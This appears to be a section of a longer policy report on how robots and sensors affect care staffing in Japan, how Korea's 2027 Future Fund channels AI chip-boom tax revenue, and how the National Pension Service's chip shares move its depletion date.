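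A care home that needs fewer staff hours keeps the money it saves. The public budget gains only if the government later cuts care fees or lets them lag behind wages. Instead, a year ahead of schedule, the government raised fees by 2.03% in 2026, almost entirely to keep care workers' pay in line with other jobs, according to the ministry's *令和８年度介護報酬改定について* (2026). The increase funds a raise of ¥10,000 a month, with another ¥7,000 for care workers whose employers try to raise productivity or cooperate with other providers.

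### The workers Japan needs by 2040

The ministry projects how many care workers Japan will need by adding up estimates from the country's 47 prefectures. The latest projection, from 2024, is 2.72 million workers in 2040, 570,000 more than the 2.15 million who worked in care in 2022. The previous projection, in the ministry's *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, was 2.8 million for 2040.

Japan has to add 570,000 care workers. To stay on course, it needed about 63,000 more each year until 2026. Instead, the workforce fell to 2.126 million in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, widening the gap to about 594,000. Care employers had 4.08 openings for every applicant in fiscal 2024, compared with 1.14 across all occupations.

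Because many care workers are part-time and machines save hours, the need for staff is better measured in full-time equivalents than by headcount. According to the ministry's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数（実人員と常勤換算従事者数）*, Japan had the equivalent of 1.63 million full-time care workers in 2022 and will need 2.06 million in 2040, a gap of about 430,000.

### Which parts of a shift the machines reach

At one nursing home in the 2024 trial, care workers logged their time. In an eight-hour shift, they spent 258 minutes on direct care, such as washing, feeding and taking people to the toilet. They spent another 56 minutes walking the corridors, keeping records and talking to colleagues. The remaining 166 minutes went to other chores, breaks and standby.

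| Part of the shift | Technology | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Moving people between bed, wheelchair and bath | Lifting machines, wearable back supports | Less strain on staff, though not always less time |
| Night rounds | Sensors for movement, breathing and heart rate | Staff visit when a sensor shows a reason to |
| Toileting | Sensors that estimate how full the bladder is | Fewer wasted trips and wet beds |
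| Walking | Motorized walkers | Some residents need less help |
| Records and handovers | Headsets, record-keeping software, language-model assistants | Less typing and less searching for colleagues |
| Laundry, meal trays | Humanoids and other robots now in trials | Fewer chores for care workers |

Sensors have spread much faster than machines that touch residents. Japan's Care Work Foundation surveyed 8,955 care providers in October 2025. Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026) reports that 66.7% of the residential facilities surveyed used bed sensors every day and 9.1% used lifting aids. Only 1.0% of all providers used robots that talk with residents. A 2017 survey by the same foundation found monitoring robots in 14.9% of nursing homes and lifting aids in 7.7%. The surveys asked somewhat different questions, but the use of lifting aids seems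 to have grown little, even though the government pays up to ¥1 million for a lifting or bathing robot and only ¥300,000 for most other devices.

Popular technology such as sensors, headsets and software can save only limited time because it mostly affects the 56 minutes of walking, records and communication, which is 12% of the shift. Language-model assistants that turn spoken notes into records or draft a handover affect those same minutes. Saving much more time would require reducing the time staff spend on direct care or chores.

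The newest robots are designed for chores. *'세탁물 정리하는 로봇, 삼킴 살피는 AI' 日 돌봄 해법은* (Seo, 2026) describes a robot that shakes out T-shirts and spreads them flat. Its developer wants robots to take over work that care staff do not have to do themselves. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a wheeled humanoid called D1 carried trays of dishes in a trial at a hospital in Nagoya. The start-up Donut Robotics and the care home operator Charm Care have been testing humanoids since July 2026, and Charm Care is investing ¥300 million in the start-up, according to an APOC Wire press release, *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). Donut's newer model, Cinnamon 2, was still in development in September 2026, and the company planned to start leasing it by the end of the year, according to News On Japan's *Japan Bets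 on Physical AI*.

These trials are too recent to compare with the ministry's time studies. The potential is larger than for sensors, because chores, breaks and standby together take three times as long as rounds and records. A humanoid that could lift people safely could also help with direct care.

### Homes with robots employed more people

The largest study of robots and staffing, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that care homes used robots to cut jobs. It analyzed 857 Japanese nursing homes that answered the foundation's 2017 survey. About 26% of them had at least one robot, most often a monitoring system.

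Homes that buy robots tend to be larger and better managed, so simply comparing them with other homes could mislead. The economists therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. By 2017 some prefectures planned to subsidize more than one robot per nursing home, while others planned to subsidize none. The two groups had similar labor markets and shortages of care workers, so the robots probably explain the extra staff in homes that bought them because of a generous subsidy.

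By this method, homes with robots had 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have part-time or temporary contracts. The number of non-regular care workers roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. Managers at homes with robots were also less likely to call staff retention a problem.

The survey counted employees but not their hours, so a home that replaced 10 full-time workers with 20 half-time workers would report 10 more employees for the same total hours. Eggleston and colleagues also found no effect on revenue, and with fixed fees a home could hardly have paid for a quarter more staff hours. The simple comparison showed only 3% to 8% more staff, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size.

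Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, followed homes from 2020 to 2022 and found that employment and retention rose along with robot use. The link was strongest for non-regular workers and monitoring robots. Staff shifted toward tasks that need human touch, and homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer pressure ulcers. These are correlations, so good management could explain part of them.

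Both studies suggest that robots help mainly by making care jobs easier to fill and keep. That could reduce the shortage even if robots save no staff hours. About 15.7% of care workers left their employer in the year covered by a 2022 survey. With 2.15 million workers, lowering that rate by one percentage point would mean about 21,000 fewer departures a year, although many people who leave take another care job.

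### When robots create work

In the interview *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright describes spending seven months in a Japanese care home. He first observed how staff worked without robots, then followed the introduction of three. Hug was a lifting machine, Paro was a robotic seal for comforting residents, and Pepper was a small humanoid that led recreation sessions. The home's director decided that none of them saved enough labor, and the home eventually stopped using all three.

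Wright concluded in *Robots Won't Save Japan* that "the care robots themselves required care," as quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*. Staff had to fetch the robots, clean them, start them up, explain them to residents repeatedly, watch them during use and put them away. A resident who cannot stand may need lifting eight times a day. If a machine adds two minutes to each lift, it adds 16 minutes of staff time a day for that resident, though it protects the staff's backs.

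Wright studied one home and older machines, but the national survey found a similar pattern. Lifting aids and talking robots, which failed in that home, are still rare. A bed sensor needs little handling once someone has installed it.

### What the government's trials measured

The ministry's 2024 trial covered nine private care homes and one nursing home, according to *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025), its slides for a government panel on deregulation. The homes installed sensors, headsets and record-keeping software, and some added bathing equipment. They also hired or reassigned care assistants, who do chores that require no care training.

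Across the ten homes, the average number of full-time-equivalent care workers and nurses per 100 residents fell 8%, from 37.2 before the trial to 34.2 afterwards. The change at individual homes ranged from an 18% decrease to a 1% increase.

The remaining staff spent more of their time with residents. At the six private homes new to the program, direct care rose from 234 to 251 minutes per eight-hour shift. The share of staff with low stress rose from 49% to 56%. At one home, night staff no longer had to patrol several floors as often and used the time saved to write rosters and records.

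The machines alone would probably save less than 8%. The time study left out chores that had passed to assistants, whom the home also has to hire and pay. At the nursing home, resignations and sick leave caused part of the fall in staff numbers during the trial, though managers said the technology helped them maintain the level of care. The trial also had no comparison group of homes that changed nothing.

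Since 2021, Japan's night-shift rules have let older-style nursing homes work with up to 20% fewer people if they have sensors for every resident and headsets for all night staff. A home with 61 to 80 residents needs 2.4 night workers instead of 3, which in practice means two people all night and a third for part of it.

### One home's hours, and the national shortage

Suppose a home with 100 residents matches the average of the six new private homes, its full-time staff work 40 hours a week, and everyone divides their time as in the time study.

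| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time-equivalent staff | 38.0 | 34.7 |
| Staff hours | 1,518 | 1,387 |
| Hours of direct care | 739 | 725 |
| Hours of other work, breaks and standby | 779 | 661 |
| Direct care per resident per day, minutes | 63 | 62 |

The home saves 131 staff hours a week, or 8.6%. Nearly all of the savings come from work other than direct care, and each resident gets about as much attention as before. If the home had kept all its staff, the same change would have given each resident 68 minutes of attention a day.

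Japanese care homes can use each hour that robots and sensors save to provide more care or to manage with fewer staff, but not both. A ministry panel recommended in July 2025 that homes use the freed time for direct care, shorter working hours, holidays and training. All of these improve care jobs, but they leave fewer saved hours to offset the staff shortage.

The table below assumes homes use the whole saving to run with fewer staff. Residential facilities employ almost half of Japan's care workers, so they would need about 1 million of the 2.06 million full-time equivalents in 2040. The 25% saving is the ministry's target for the most advanced providers, based on an earlier trial.

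| Saving in staff hours | Full-time workers saved in 2040 | Share of the 430,000 gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% in residential care only | 86,000 | 20% |
| 8.6% in all care | 178,000 | 41% |
| 25% in residential care only | 250,000 | 58% |
| 25% in all care | 515,000 | 120% |

The evidence supports only the first row. Bed sensors and headsets do little for a home helper who travels between clients, so the second and fourth rows would need different technology. The third would require about three times the saving in the 2024 trial. The true share of residential care may be somewhat higher, because home helpers often work short hours.

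The savings would be modest. Care workers earn about ¥300,000 a month, an estimate based on the size of the 2026 raise in yen and in percent. The example home would save about ¥12 million a year in wages, before the cost of equipment and assistants. That is 5% of what the insurance pays a typical private home of that size. Employing 86,000 fewer workers would save about ¥310 billion a year, or 2% of the cost of care. Even if the government recovered all of this through lower fees, it would cover little more than one fee increase like that of 2026.

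### The 2024 staffing rule and who uses it

In 2021, the insurer SOMPO's care subsidiary proposed that homes with good technology be allowed to employ fewer people than the standard requires, according to the Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023). The ministry agreed to this for private care homes in 2024. Those that qualify need 0.9 staff for every three residents instead of 1, so a home with 100 residents who all need care can operate with 30 full-time equivalents instead of 33.3.

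To qualify, a home must use several technologies and divide work between care workers and assistants. It then has to run a trial of at least three months at normal staffing levels and show that:

- residents' well-being and cognitive function have not declined;
- staff work fewer hours in total, including less overtime;
- staff are no more stressed;
- direct care takes up a larger share of working time.

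It also needs emergency staff who live nearby, regular equipment checks and a safety committee, and it has to repeat the measurements every year.

By the end of November 2025, only nine of more than 6,000 private care homes, run by three operators, used the exemption. The paperwork may deter some homes. A more basic reason is that most homes already employ more people than the law requires. The ordinary rule allows 3 residents per worker, but in 2023 private homes averaged 2.6 and nursing homes 2.0, so relaxing the rule changes little for most of them. It matters most to homes like the four of the nine in the trial that ended with slightly more than 3 residents per worker.

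The ministry aims to raise the number of residents per worker by 1.3% by 2026, 8.1% by 2029 and 33.2% by 2040. Most of the increase would come in the 2030s, from technology that homes are only beginning to test. The 2040 target would mean about 2.7 residents per worker in nursing homes and 3.5 in private homes, more than even the relaxed rule allows.

### Dignity and safety

Critics worry that machines will take over the parts of care that matter most to residents and staff. Wright argues that robots tend to reduce care to a series of physical tasks and leave workers with less-skilled jobs and less time for conversation. In research that Eggleston and colleagues review, nursing staff welcome robots for heavy lifting and indirect work but have strong reservations about robots that bathe, feed or keep people company.

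Defenders answer that homes mostly use machines for other work. In the three homes that had been in the ministry's program since 2023, staff spent 23 more minutes per shift on direct care than a year earlier. The share of residents whose facial expressions staff rated as livelier rose from 16% to 61%, although staff in the program may have been inclined to see improvement. Sensors also let night staff check on residents without opening the door and waking them. Some residents may prefer a machine to a stranger when they use the toilet, while others find sensors intrusive. Homes that claim the ministry's bonus for using technology must ask residents about sensors first and may switch them off for those who object.

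Safety is a harder problem. In a summary of the nursing home research, Lee and colleagues report more falls in homes with mobility robots, possibly because frail residents tried to move around more. When a sensor reports a fall, someone still has to help the resident up. In the three longer-running homes, the time staff had free to respond to unexpected events fell from 37 to 23 minutes per shift. This drop accounts for more of the added direct care than the time saved on chores does. Homes where staff have less free time cope worse with two emergencies at once.

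The conditions for the exemption address part of this, since a home must show that residents are no worse off and must have people on call. But three months is a short time to detect an increase in falls, and the home may leave out residents whose condition worsened for reasons it considers unrelated. The lower rates of restraint and pressure ulcers in homes with robots are reassuring, but those homes generally did not have fewer staff, so the rates are little evidence of what would happen if Japan cut staffing by a quarter.

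### Korea's robots and AI companions

Korea faces a similar shortage. Eggleston and colleagues cite a forecast by the Korea Immigration Service Foundation that the country will be well short of care workers by 2028, and the Korea Herald reported that it might need foreigners to fill 110,000 elderly care jobs. The government has funded research on robots for lifting, turning, toileting and feeding since 2019, but its best-known programs are for older people who live alone.

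Local governments have handed out thousands of Hyodol dolls, which talk to their owners, remind them to take medicine and alert a social worker if they stop moving for a long time. Other local governments use CareCall, a service from the internet company Naver that phones people regularly, asks how they are and flags worrying answers. These programs save social workers some time on check-in calls and visits, and they may reach people whom nobody would otherwise call. They do not wash or feed anyone, so they hardly reduce the staff hours that a care home needs.

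Korea has tightened its staffing rules, while Japan has loosened its own. In 2025 Korea lowered the maximum number of residents per care worker in nursing homes from 2.3 to 2.1. Homes therefore need about 10% more care workers for the same number of residents, which is more than the share of staff that Japanese homes saved in the 2024 trial.

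## Korea's 2027 Future Fund: saving tax revenue from the AI chip boom

Hiring more care workers takes public money, and Korea's government expects to collect 56% more tax in 2027 than it did in 2025. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, are earning record profits from the AI boom. On December 2, 2026, the National Assembly approved a Future Fund that will hold much of the extra revenue. It should start with 201.5 trillion won ($151 billion), or about 6% of GDP. None of its four spending accounts is for pensions or elder care.

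### How chip profits became tax revenue

In September 2026 the finance ministry raised its forecast of the year's national tax revenue to 478.6 trillion won, a record 63.2 trillion won more than the last budget had assumed (서울신문, *올해 초과세수 63조원 역대 최대… 총수입은 478.6조*, 2026). Corporate tax accounted for 35 trillion won of the difference. The table combines figures from Lim Ha-eun's *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'* (2026) and Lee Hyo-jeong's *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?* (2026).

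| Trillion won | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 budget plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| National tax revenue | 373.9 | 478.6 | 584.4 |
| Corporate tax | about 85 | 136.3 | 216.7 |
| All other taxes | about 289 | 342.3 | 367.7 |
| Corporate tax as a share of the total, % | 22.6 | 28.5 | 37.1 |

Half of the 2026 increase comes from taxes other than corporate tax, and those rose first. By the end of July, total revenue was 41.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier, but corporate tax had contributed only 4.4 trillion of that. Large companies make an interim corporate tax payment, based on their first-half profits, in August and September.

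The early gains in tax revenue came from pay, property sales, share trading and spending. Income tax revenue rose 15.2% between January and April, to 44.7 trillion won, because companies paid larger bonuses and people sold more property (Financial News, 2026). Some chip workers received bonuses of around $400,000 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *South Korea may be getting too old*). Revenue from the securities transaction tax, a small charge on share sales, nearly quadrupled to 4.1 trillion won as the stock market boomed and the tax rate went up. Value-added tax revenue also grew because spending and imports rose.

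Little of this went to the pension system. Workers pay National Pension contributions only on income up to a monthly ceiling, so a large bonus brings in a lot of income tax but hardly any contributions. The pension reserve did gain from its shares in the chipmakers.

Corporate tax is also the least predictable of the large taxes. Its share of revenue fell to 18.6% in 2024, after a slump in company profits. Between 2023 and 2025, tax revenue fell short of the original budgets by a total of 95.7 trillion won. In 2026 the forecast was too low. The finance ministry had used an AI model to estimate company profits in March, and Finance Minister Lee Hyoung-il told lawmakers that it had not predicted the boom.

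### Windfall revenue and excess tax revenue

The budget ministry distinguishes windfall revenue from excess tax revenue. Windfall revenue is tax revenue above its long-term trend, for example because of a boom in one industry. Excess tax revenue is tax revenue above the government's forecast. If Korea collects exactly what it has forecast for 2027, excess tax revenue will be zero, but windfall revenue will still be 158.5 trillion won.

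The distinction has a legal purpose. According to Segye Ilbo's *'초과→추가세수' 용어 변경 왜* (2026), the government needs a supplementary budget to spend excess tax revenue but can plan for windfall revenue in the regular budget.

According to *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (Jun, 2026), the ministry sets a benchmark based on the average yearly growth of national tax revenue over the past decade. Revenue above the benchmark goes into the Future Fund. If revenue later falls below it, the government can move money from the fund back to the main budget.

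Suppose the benchmark for next year is 400 trillion won and the ministry forecasts 550 trillion, so the fund receives the difference, 150 trillion. If the benchmark grows 5% a year, it reaches 441 trillion two years later. If the forecast for that year is only 420 trillion, the government can take 21 trillion from the fund to fill the gap.

One weakness of the rule is that the ministry calculates the transfer from forecast revenue, so the fund can be credited with money that the government never collects. If corporate tax revenue in 2027 were 20% below the plan, the shortfall would be 43 trillion won, more than the fund will spend on projects that year.

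The boom will also raise the benchmark. Tax revenue is on course to grow 28% in 2026 and 22% in 2027. If it grew 4% in each of the other eight years of a decade, the ten-year average would be about 8%. Unless the ministry excludes the boom years, the benchmark could rise faster than revenue even in normal years, and the government could draw on the fund in those years.

### What the money is for

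In September, the government proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won, nearly all of it windfall revenue. After the budget vote, an official said the fund would also receive 39.2 trillion won of 2026's excess tax revenue, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

| Trillion won | September proposal | After the budget vote |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 162.3 | 201.5 |
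| Spending through the four accounts in 2027 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Reserve | 104.4 | 129.2 |
| Other uses, including less borrowing | 12.5 | 33.3 |

Lim Yong-woo (2026), in *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*, gives the final size of the four accounts:

- growth industries, 13.7 trillion won, for AI and fields such as nuclear power and quantum technology;
- regions, 9.8 trillion won, for development outside the capital area;
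- education and talent, 9.0 trillion won, including repairs to old school buildings;
- youth, 6.4 trillion won, for young people's jobs and housing.

The fund benefits older people only slightly. The National Assembly raised total spending by 4.1 trillion won, to 825 trillion, and the fund pays for the increase. Lawmakers added money for many items, including an allowance for war veterans.

The 39 trillion won in the four accounts is about 1.2% of GDP. The average OECD government spends about 1.4% of GDP on long-term care, so Korea could have used the money to pay for a large expansion of care for a year, though it would still have had to find the care workers.

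The government chose these priorities to raise Korea's potential growth rate. The budget ministry calls the fund a platform for doing so, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch 'future fund' with 'windfall revenue' amid chip boom* (2026). If the investments work, they could later help older people by enlarging the tax base. The support for housing and young families might also raise the birth rate, but a child born in 2027 will not pay contributions until the late 2040s.

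### One year of the boom against decades of aging

Planned government debt in 2027 is 1,509.5 trillion won, or 48.0% of GDP (Park Gwang-on, 2026, *825조 예산, 미래기금 손봤지만…"빚 내 쌓는 구조 여전" vs "합리적 절충"*). That implies a GDP of about 3,145 trillion won, which can be used to compare the fund with the OECD's pension projections.

National Pension spending is projected to rise by 4.6 percentage points of GDP by 2050, or about 145 trillion won a year in a 2027-sized economy. Windfall revenue in 2027 is 158.5 trillion won, or 5.0% of GDP. A permanent windfall of this size would cover the whole increase, with a little left over for health and long-term care.

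The National Assembly Budget Office, parliament's forecaster, projects windfall revenue in 2027 and 2028 but none in 2029 or 2030.

Saving a temporary windfall and spending only the returns would help much less. If the 129.2 trillion won reserve earned 4% a year above inflation, it would bring in about 5 trillion won a year, less than 4% of the increase in pension spending. If Korea saved the entire fund and the same amount of windfall revenue again in 2028, it would have 360 trillion won. At the same rate, that would earn about 14 trillion won a year, or a tenth of the increase.

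Korea could also leave the reserve alone until pension costs peak. By 2050 it would grow to about 318 trillion won in today's prices. That would pay for the increase in pension spending for just over two years if the economy were still its 2027 size, and for less time if it had grown.

The reserve is unlikely to last that long. If the government kept spending 39 trillion won a year and added no new money, the reserve would run out in a little over three years. New windfall revenue in 2028 would make it last longer. The government and the ruling party have rejected warnings that the fund could be empty in four to five years, according to Financial News' *Expansionary Fiscal Policy for 1–2 Years, Then a Gradual Slowdown* (2026). They plan to slow spending growth after a year or two.

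### Save, repay debt or prepare for pensions

The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026) reported that the main opposition People Power Party wanted to use the revenue to repay government debt but accepted a compromise. Under the compromise, the government can change spending on the fund's main items by up to 20% without parliament's approval, down from 30% in the proposal, and can use the reserve to redeem government bonds.

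Several economists criticize the compromise because Korea is still borrowing while it builds up the reserve. Hwang Sung-hyun of Incheon National University objects that debt keeps growing despite high tax revenue. Hong Woo-hyung of Dongguk University says the government should first reduce its debt and set money aside for future pensions. He sees the fund as borrowing to invest in risky assets.

Whether borrowing to save makes sense depends on the returns. If the reserve earns one percentage point more than the government pays on its bonds, the budget gains about 1.3 trillion won a year, and if it earns one point less, the budget loses the same amount. Using the whole reserve to reduce debt would lower the debt ratio from 48% of GDP to about 44%. That would also help with aging, because a government with less debt can borrow more when pension costs rise.

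The government argues that a reserve keeps spending steady. A presidential official said it would be irresponsible to spend heavily when tax revenue is high and cut back when it is low, according to Financial News' *Cheong Wa Dae* (2026). Some economists consider the final version a reasonable compromise because parliament gained more control and the fund can respond to changing conditions.

A reserve steadies the budget only if the government limits its spending in good years. Lee Hyo-jeong reported that 125 of the 131 projects in the September plan received at least as much money as the ministries asked for, which suggests little restraint.

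### Why schools object

Much of the windfall would have gone to schools and local governments under the old rules. Since 1972, Korea has automatically given local education offices a fixed share of domestic tax revenue, now 20.79%. Local governments receive another 19.24%. On 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue, these shares would have come to about 33 trillion won for schools and 30 trillion won for local governments.

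The government's plan replaces the fixed education share with a formula based on economic growth and the number of school-age children. Local governments keep their percentage, but it no longer applies to money that goes into the fund. Regional education superintendents and civic groups want to keep the fixed education share. Budget Minister Park Hong-geun has promised that education spending on children will not fall.

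Aging is the strongest argument for the change. Korea had 5.91 million people aged 3 to 17 in 2025, a third fewer than in 2010, while schools still received the same share of a growing tax base. An aging country can reasonably move money away from a shrinking school system. But Korea is moving the money to universities, early childhood programs and adult education, and leaving care for older people to other budgets.

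### A dividend or a new tax

Some Koreans want to share the gains from AI more directly. In June 2026, before the government announced the fund, ideas under discussion included an excess-profits tax on AI companies, a robot tax, and dividends or a basic income for the public (Segye Ilbo, *AI가 뒤흔드는 노동… 소득 분배·복지 체계 재설계해야*, 2026).

A dividend would be simple to pay. The 2027 windfall would come to about 3 million won ($2,300) for each of Korea's roughly 52 million people. If it went only to people over 65, each would get about 15 million won, or 1.3 million won a month for a year. But the payments would probably have to end after 2028, by which time many retirees might depend on them.

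Critics already see the fund as a step toward a basic income. Financial News' *6 Trillion Won in Cash-Like Support Programs Included in Future Response Fund* (2026) reported that the September plan included about 6 trillion won of cash-like support. The National Assembly later moved the allowances for children, births and marriages to the main budget.

An excess-profits tax charges a higher rate on profits above a normal level. It would raise more from the chipmakers during the boom, but that money, like other windfall revenue, would stop when the boom ended. It would also make the budget more dependent on one industry. Jun (2026), in *OECD urges stronger fiscal discipline amid aging population pressures*, reports that the OECD advised Korea to rely more on consumption taxes, whose revenue depends less on company profits.

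A robot tax would charge companies for automating work in Korea, which the country's so-called robot tax of 2017 did not do. It would be largely unrelated to the chip windfall, which comes mostly from exports. The tax could replace some of the contributions lost when machines take over Korean jobs, but it might also discourage companies from automating work that a shrinking workforce can no longer do.

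### What happens when the boom ends

At the Bank of Korea in Seoul on November 12, 2026, the Harvard economist Kenneth Rogoff warned of "a bursting of the AI bubble at some point," which he expected to be very painful, according to a Korea Herald report cited in EconoTimes' *Rogoff Warns South Korea's AI Boom Could Deepen Fiscal Strains* (2026). He thought the boom had left Korea better placed than countries that missed it. But he urged officials to limit new spending commitments while times were good, because public demands grow along with revenue.

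The 2027 budget goes against that advice. Zhao (2026), in *借半导体红利重注AI！韩国820万亿预算落地，创历年来最高支出增速*, reports that total spending rises 13.3% and is due to pass 1,000 trillion won by 2030. That would be over a fifth more than in 2027, and the National Assembly Budget Office expects no windfall in 2030. The family allowances are permanent commitments of the kind Rogoff had in mind. If revenue fell, they would compete with pensions and care for the remaining money.

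Rogoff also said that older Koreans own most of the wealth and housing, while younger workers are more exposed to losing jobs to AI. This supports the government's decision to spend the money on young people. But Goldman Sachs research shows that much of older Koreans' wealth is hard to spend.

More than 60% of Korean household wealth is in property and other non-financial assets. Fewer than a quarter of older households with retirement savings could cover their living costs from financial assets. Only 1.8% of homeowners over 75 have a reverse mortgage, which turns part of a home's value into income. Retirees in Japan, Taiwan and the United States draw down their savings, but Koreans in their sixties save 37% of their income, more than any other age group.

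Goldman Sachs expects this to hold back the economy. It uses a dependency ratio that counts children as well as older people, and the United Nations projects that Korea's will rise by 1.5 points a year over the next decade. Each one-point rise lowers annual consumer spending growth by 0.10 to 0.17 percentage points, so growth would be about 0.15 to 0.25 points lower each year. Retail sales are still close to their 2019 level despite the export boom.

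Weak consumer spending also limits revenue from value-added tax, which leaves the budget more dependent on corporate tax. Higher pensions or better public care might raise spending, since older people would have less reason to save for emergencies. But the effect could be small, because many Koreans save to leave something to their children.

### Selling AI to the world

Korea's windfall comes from selling AI hardware, mostly to foreign buyers, rather than from AI doing Korean jobs. Foreign companies buy Korean memory chips for their data centers, and the Korean government taxes the chipmakers' profits. If those companies stopped building data centers, the windfall would end even if AI kept taking over more work in Korea. AI labor inside the country would affect the budget separately, including through the shift from wages to profits that widens the deficit in the European simulation.

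When a Japanese or Italian company pays for AI services, part of the money goes to data center owners, who spend some of it on Korean chips. So Korea indirectly receives some of the payments that make up Japan's digital deficit. Most aging countries cannot copy the fund, because countries cannot all be net sellers of AI.

To set up a fund like Korea's, a country needs companies that earn unusually high profits from AI and pay tax on them at home. Taiwan is the closest match because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and its population is also aging fast. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the machines that print those chips. The United States has the largest AI companies, but the federal government gets little of its revenue from corporate tax and would have to borrow any money it put into a fund.

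Since 2024, Ireland has put about 0.8% of GDP a year into the Future Ireland Fund, which is meant to help with the costs of an aging population, such as pensions and health care. The money comes from a windfall in corporate tax paid by foreign companies, mainly in technology and pharmaceuticals. Ireland's government cannot draw on the fund until 2041, while Korea's can start spending from its fund in the first year.

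## Korea's National Pension Service: paying pensions from shares in AI companies

The Korean government taxes the chipmakers' profits, and the country's public pension system owns shares in the chipmakers. The National Pension Service (NPS) collects more in contributions than it pays out and invests the rest. Its reserves grew from 1,458 trillion won at the end of 2025 to 1,866 trillion won in June 2026, mostly because Korean chip shares soared. The fund then lost half of that gain in three months.

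### Owning capital instead of taxing it

Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines create more of the value and workers less, most of the wealth will go to those who "own the robots." The income of a pension system funded by a share of wages would then grow more slowly than the economy, unless the system also owned some of the robots.

In the earlier example, automation raised output from 100 to 120, but a pension scheme that charged 25% of wages still collected 15. Capital income rose from 40 to 60, so if the scheme had also owned a quarter of all capital, it would have received 10 before and 15 after. Its total income would have grown from 25 to 30, exactly as fast as output. This works because the two percentages are equal:

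scheme's income = (contribution rate × wages) + (share of capital owned × capital income)

If the pension scheme's contribution rate equals its ownership share, it receives that percentage of national income however the income is split between workers and owners.

Korea's pension fund could earn about half of what the country would raise by applying its pension contribution rate to capital income. That rate is rising to 13%, so if capital receives 40% of national income, the contributions would be 5.2% of GDP. At the end of September the fund was worth about 53% of the GDP implied by Korea's 2027 budget. A 4.6% return on it would be 2.4% of GDP, or less after inflation.

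Owning shares protects pensions only if the fund holds the companies that end up with the profits from AI. If competition passes the gains on to customers through lower prices, the fund's shares gain no more than its income from workers' contributions does. The fund also has to buy before other investors expect the profits, because share prices reflect expected profits. If it buys after a rally, it earns an ordinary return if profits match the forecasts and loses money if they fall short.

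A 25% corporate tax works much like a nonvoting quarter share in every domestic company's profits, and the government does not have to buy it. But Korea generally cannot tax what a foreign AI company earns abroad, whereas its pension fund can own that company's shares.

### The 2025 reform and the year the money runs out

In March 2025 Korea's main parties agreed on the first change to pension contributions and benefits in 18 years (Lee Yeon-woo, 2026, *Stock rally halts Korea's pension reform debate*). The contribution rate will rise from 9% of pay to 13% in 2033, increasing by half a percentage point a year from 2026. The replacement rate, which is the pension of an average earner who contributes for 40 years as a share of average career earnings, is now 43%. The old law was lowering it toward 40%.

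The reform slowed the depletion of the reserves but did not balance the system. Between 2021 and 2025, contributions grew by an average of 4.5% a year and benefit payments by 14.3%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NPS Achieves Record Returns Amid KOSPI Rally* (2026). When the reserves are gone, contributions and taxes will have to pay for each year's pensions. In an official 2023 projection that assumed very low birth rates, pay-as-you-go contributions would have taken 42% of pay, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Financial Projection Committee, Financial Projection Results*.

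The NPS earned a record 18.82% in 2025, and 82.44% on its Korean shares, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Strong Korea Stock Returns Push Back National Pension Fund Deficit to 2050*. The health ministry and the National Assembly Budget Office then recalculated when the reserves would run out. The table takes the ministry's dates from Financial News' *A 59.71% Return Rate* (2026) and the Budget Office's from HuffPost Korea's *코스피 상승에 국민연금도 한숨 돌렸다* (2026).

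| Who calculated it | Average yearly return assumed, % | Year of depletion, before the 2025 gains | After the 2025 gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | 4.5 | 2064 | 2069 |
| Health ministry | 5.5 | 2071 | 2078 |
| Budget Office | 4.6 | 2065 | 2069 |
| Budget Office | 5.6 | not given | 2082 |

All of these dates reflect the 2025 reform but not the 2026 changes in share prices. The ministry calls its own figures a simple recalculation, and the next full official projection is due in 2028.

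The 2023 projection had the reserves running out in 2055. The reform's higher contributions delayed that date by nine years, and the gains of 2025, the best year in the fund's history, delayed it by another four or five. A higher return sustained for decades would do more than either. In 2023, an extra percentage point a year would have added only about five years. It would now add nine by the ministry's calculation and 13 by the Budget Office's, because the fund is bigger and higher contributions give it more to invest. The Budget Office finds that with two extra points, a return of 6.6% a year, the reserves would last through the whole projection.

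### What one year in the stock market is worth

Official projections give a rough estimate of how far a good or bad year of returns moves the fund's depletion date. In 2025 the NPS gained 231.6 trillion won, about 176 trillion more than the roughly 55 trillion it would have gained at the ministry's assumed 4.5% return. The ministry pushed its depletion date back by five years and the Budget Office by four, or one extra year for every 35 to 44 trillion won.

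The table applies that price to 2026. The first two rows use the gains reported in Jun's *Korea's pension fund under fire after $152 bil. drop in reserves* (2026). The last row is an estimate that assumes the fund's other assets stayed flat and its Korean shares followed the KOSPI, Korea's main share index, which fell 22% between September 30 and December 2.

| Period in 2026 | Investment gain, trillion won | Gain at 4.5% a year | Difference | Effect on depletion |
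|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | +401 | +33 | +368 | 8 to 10 years later |
| July to September | −205 | +16 | −221 | 5 to 6 years earlier |
| October 1 to December 2 | −95 | +11 | −106 | 2 to 3 years earlier |

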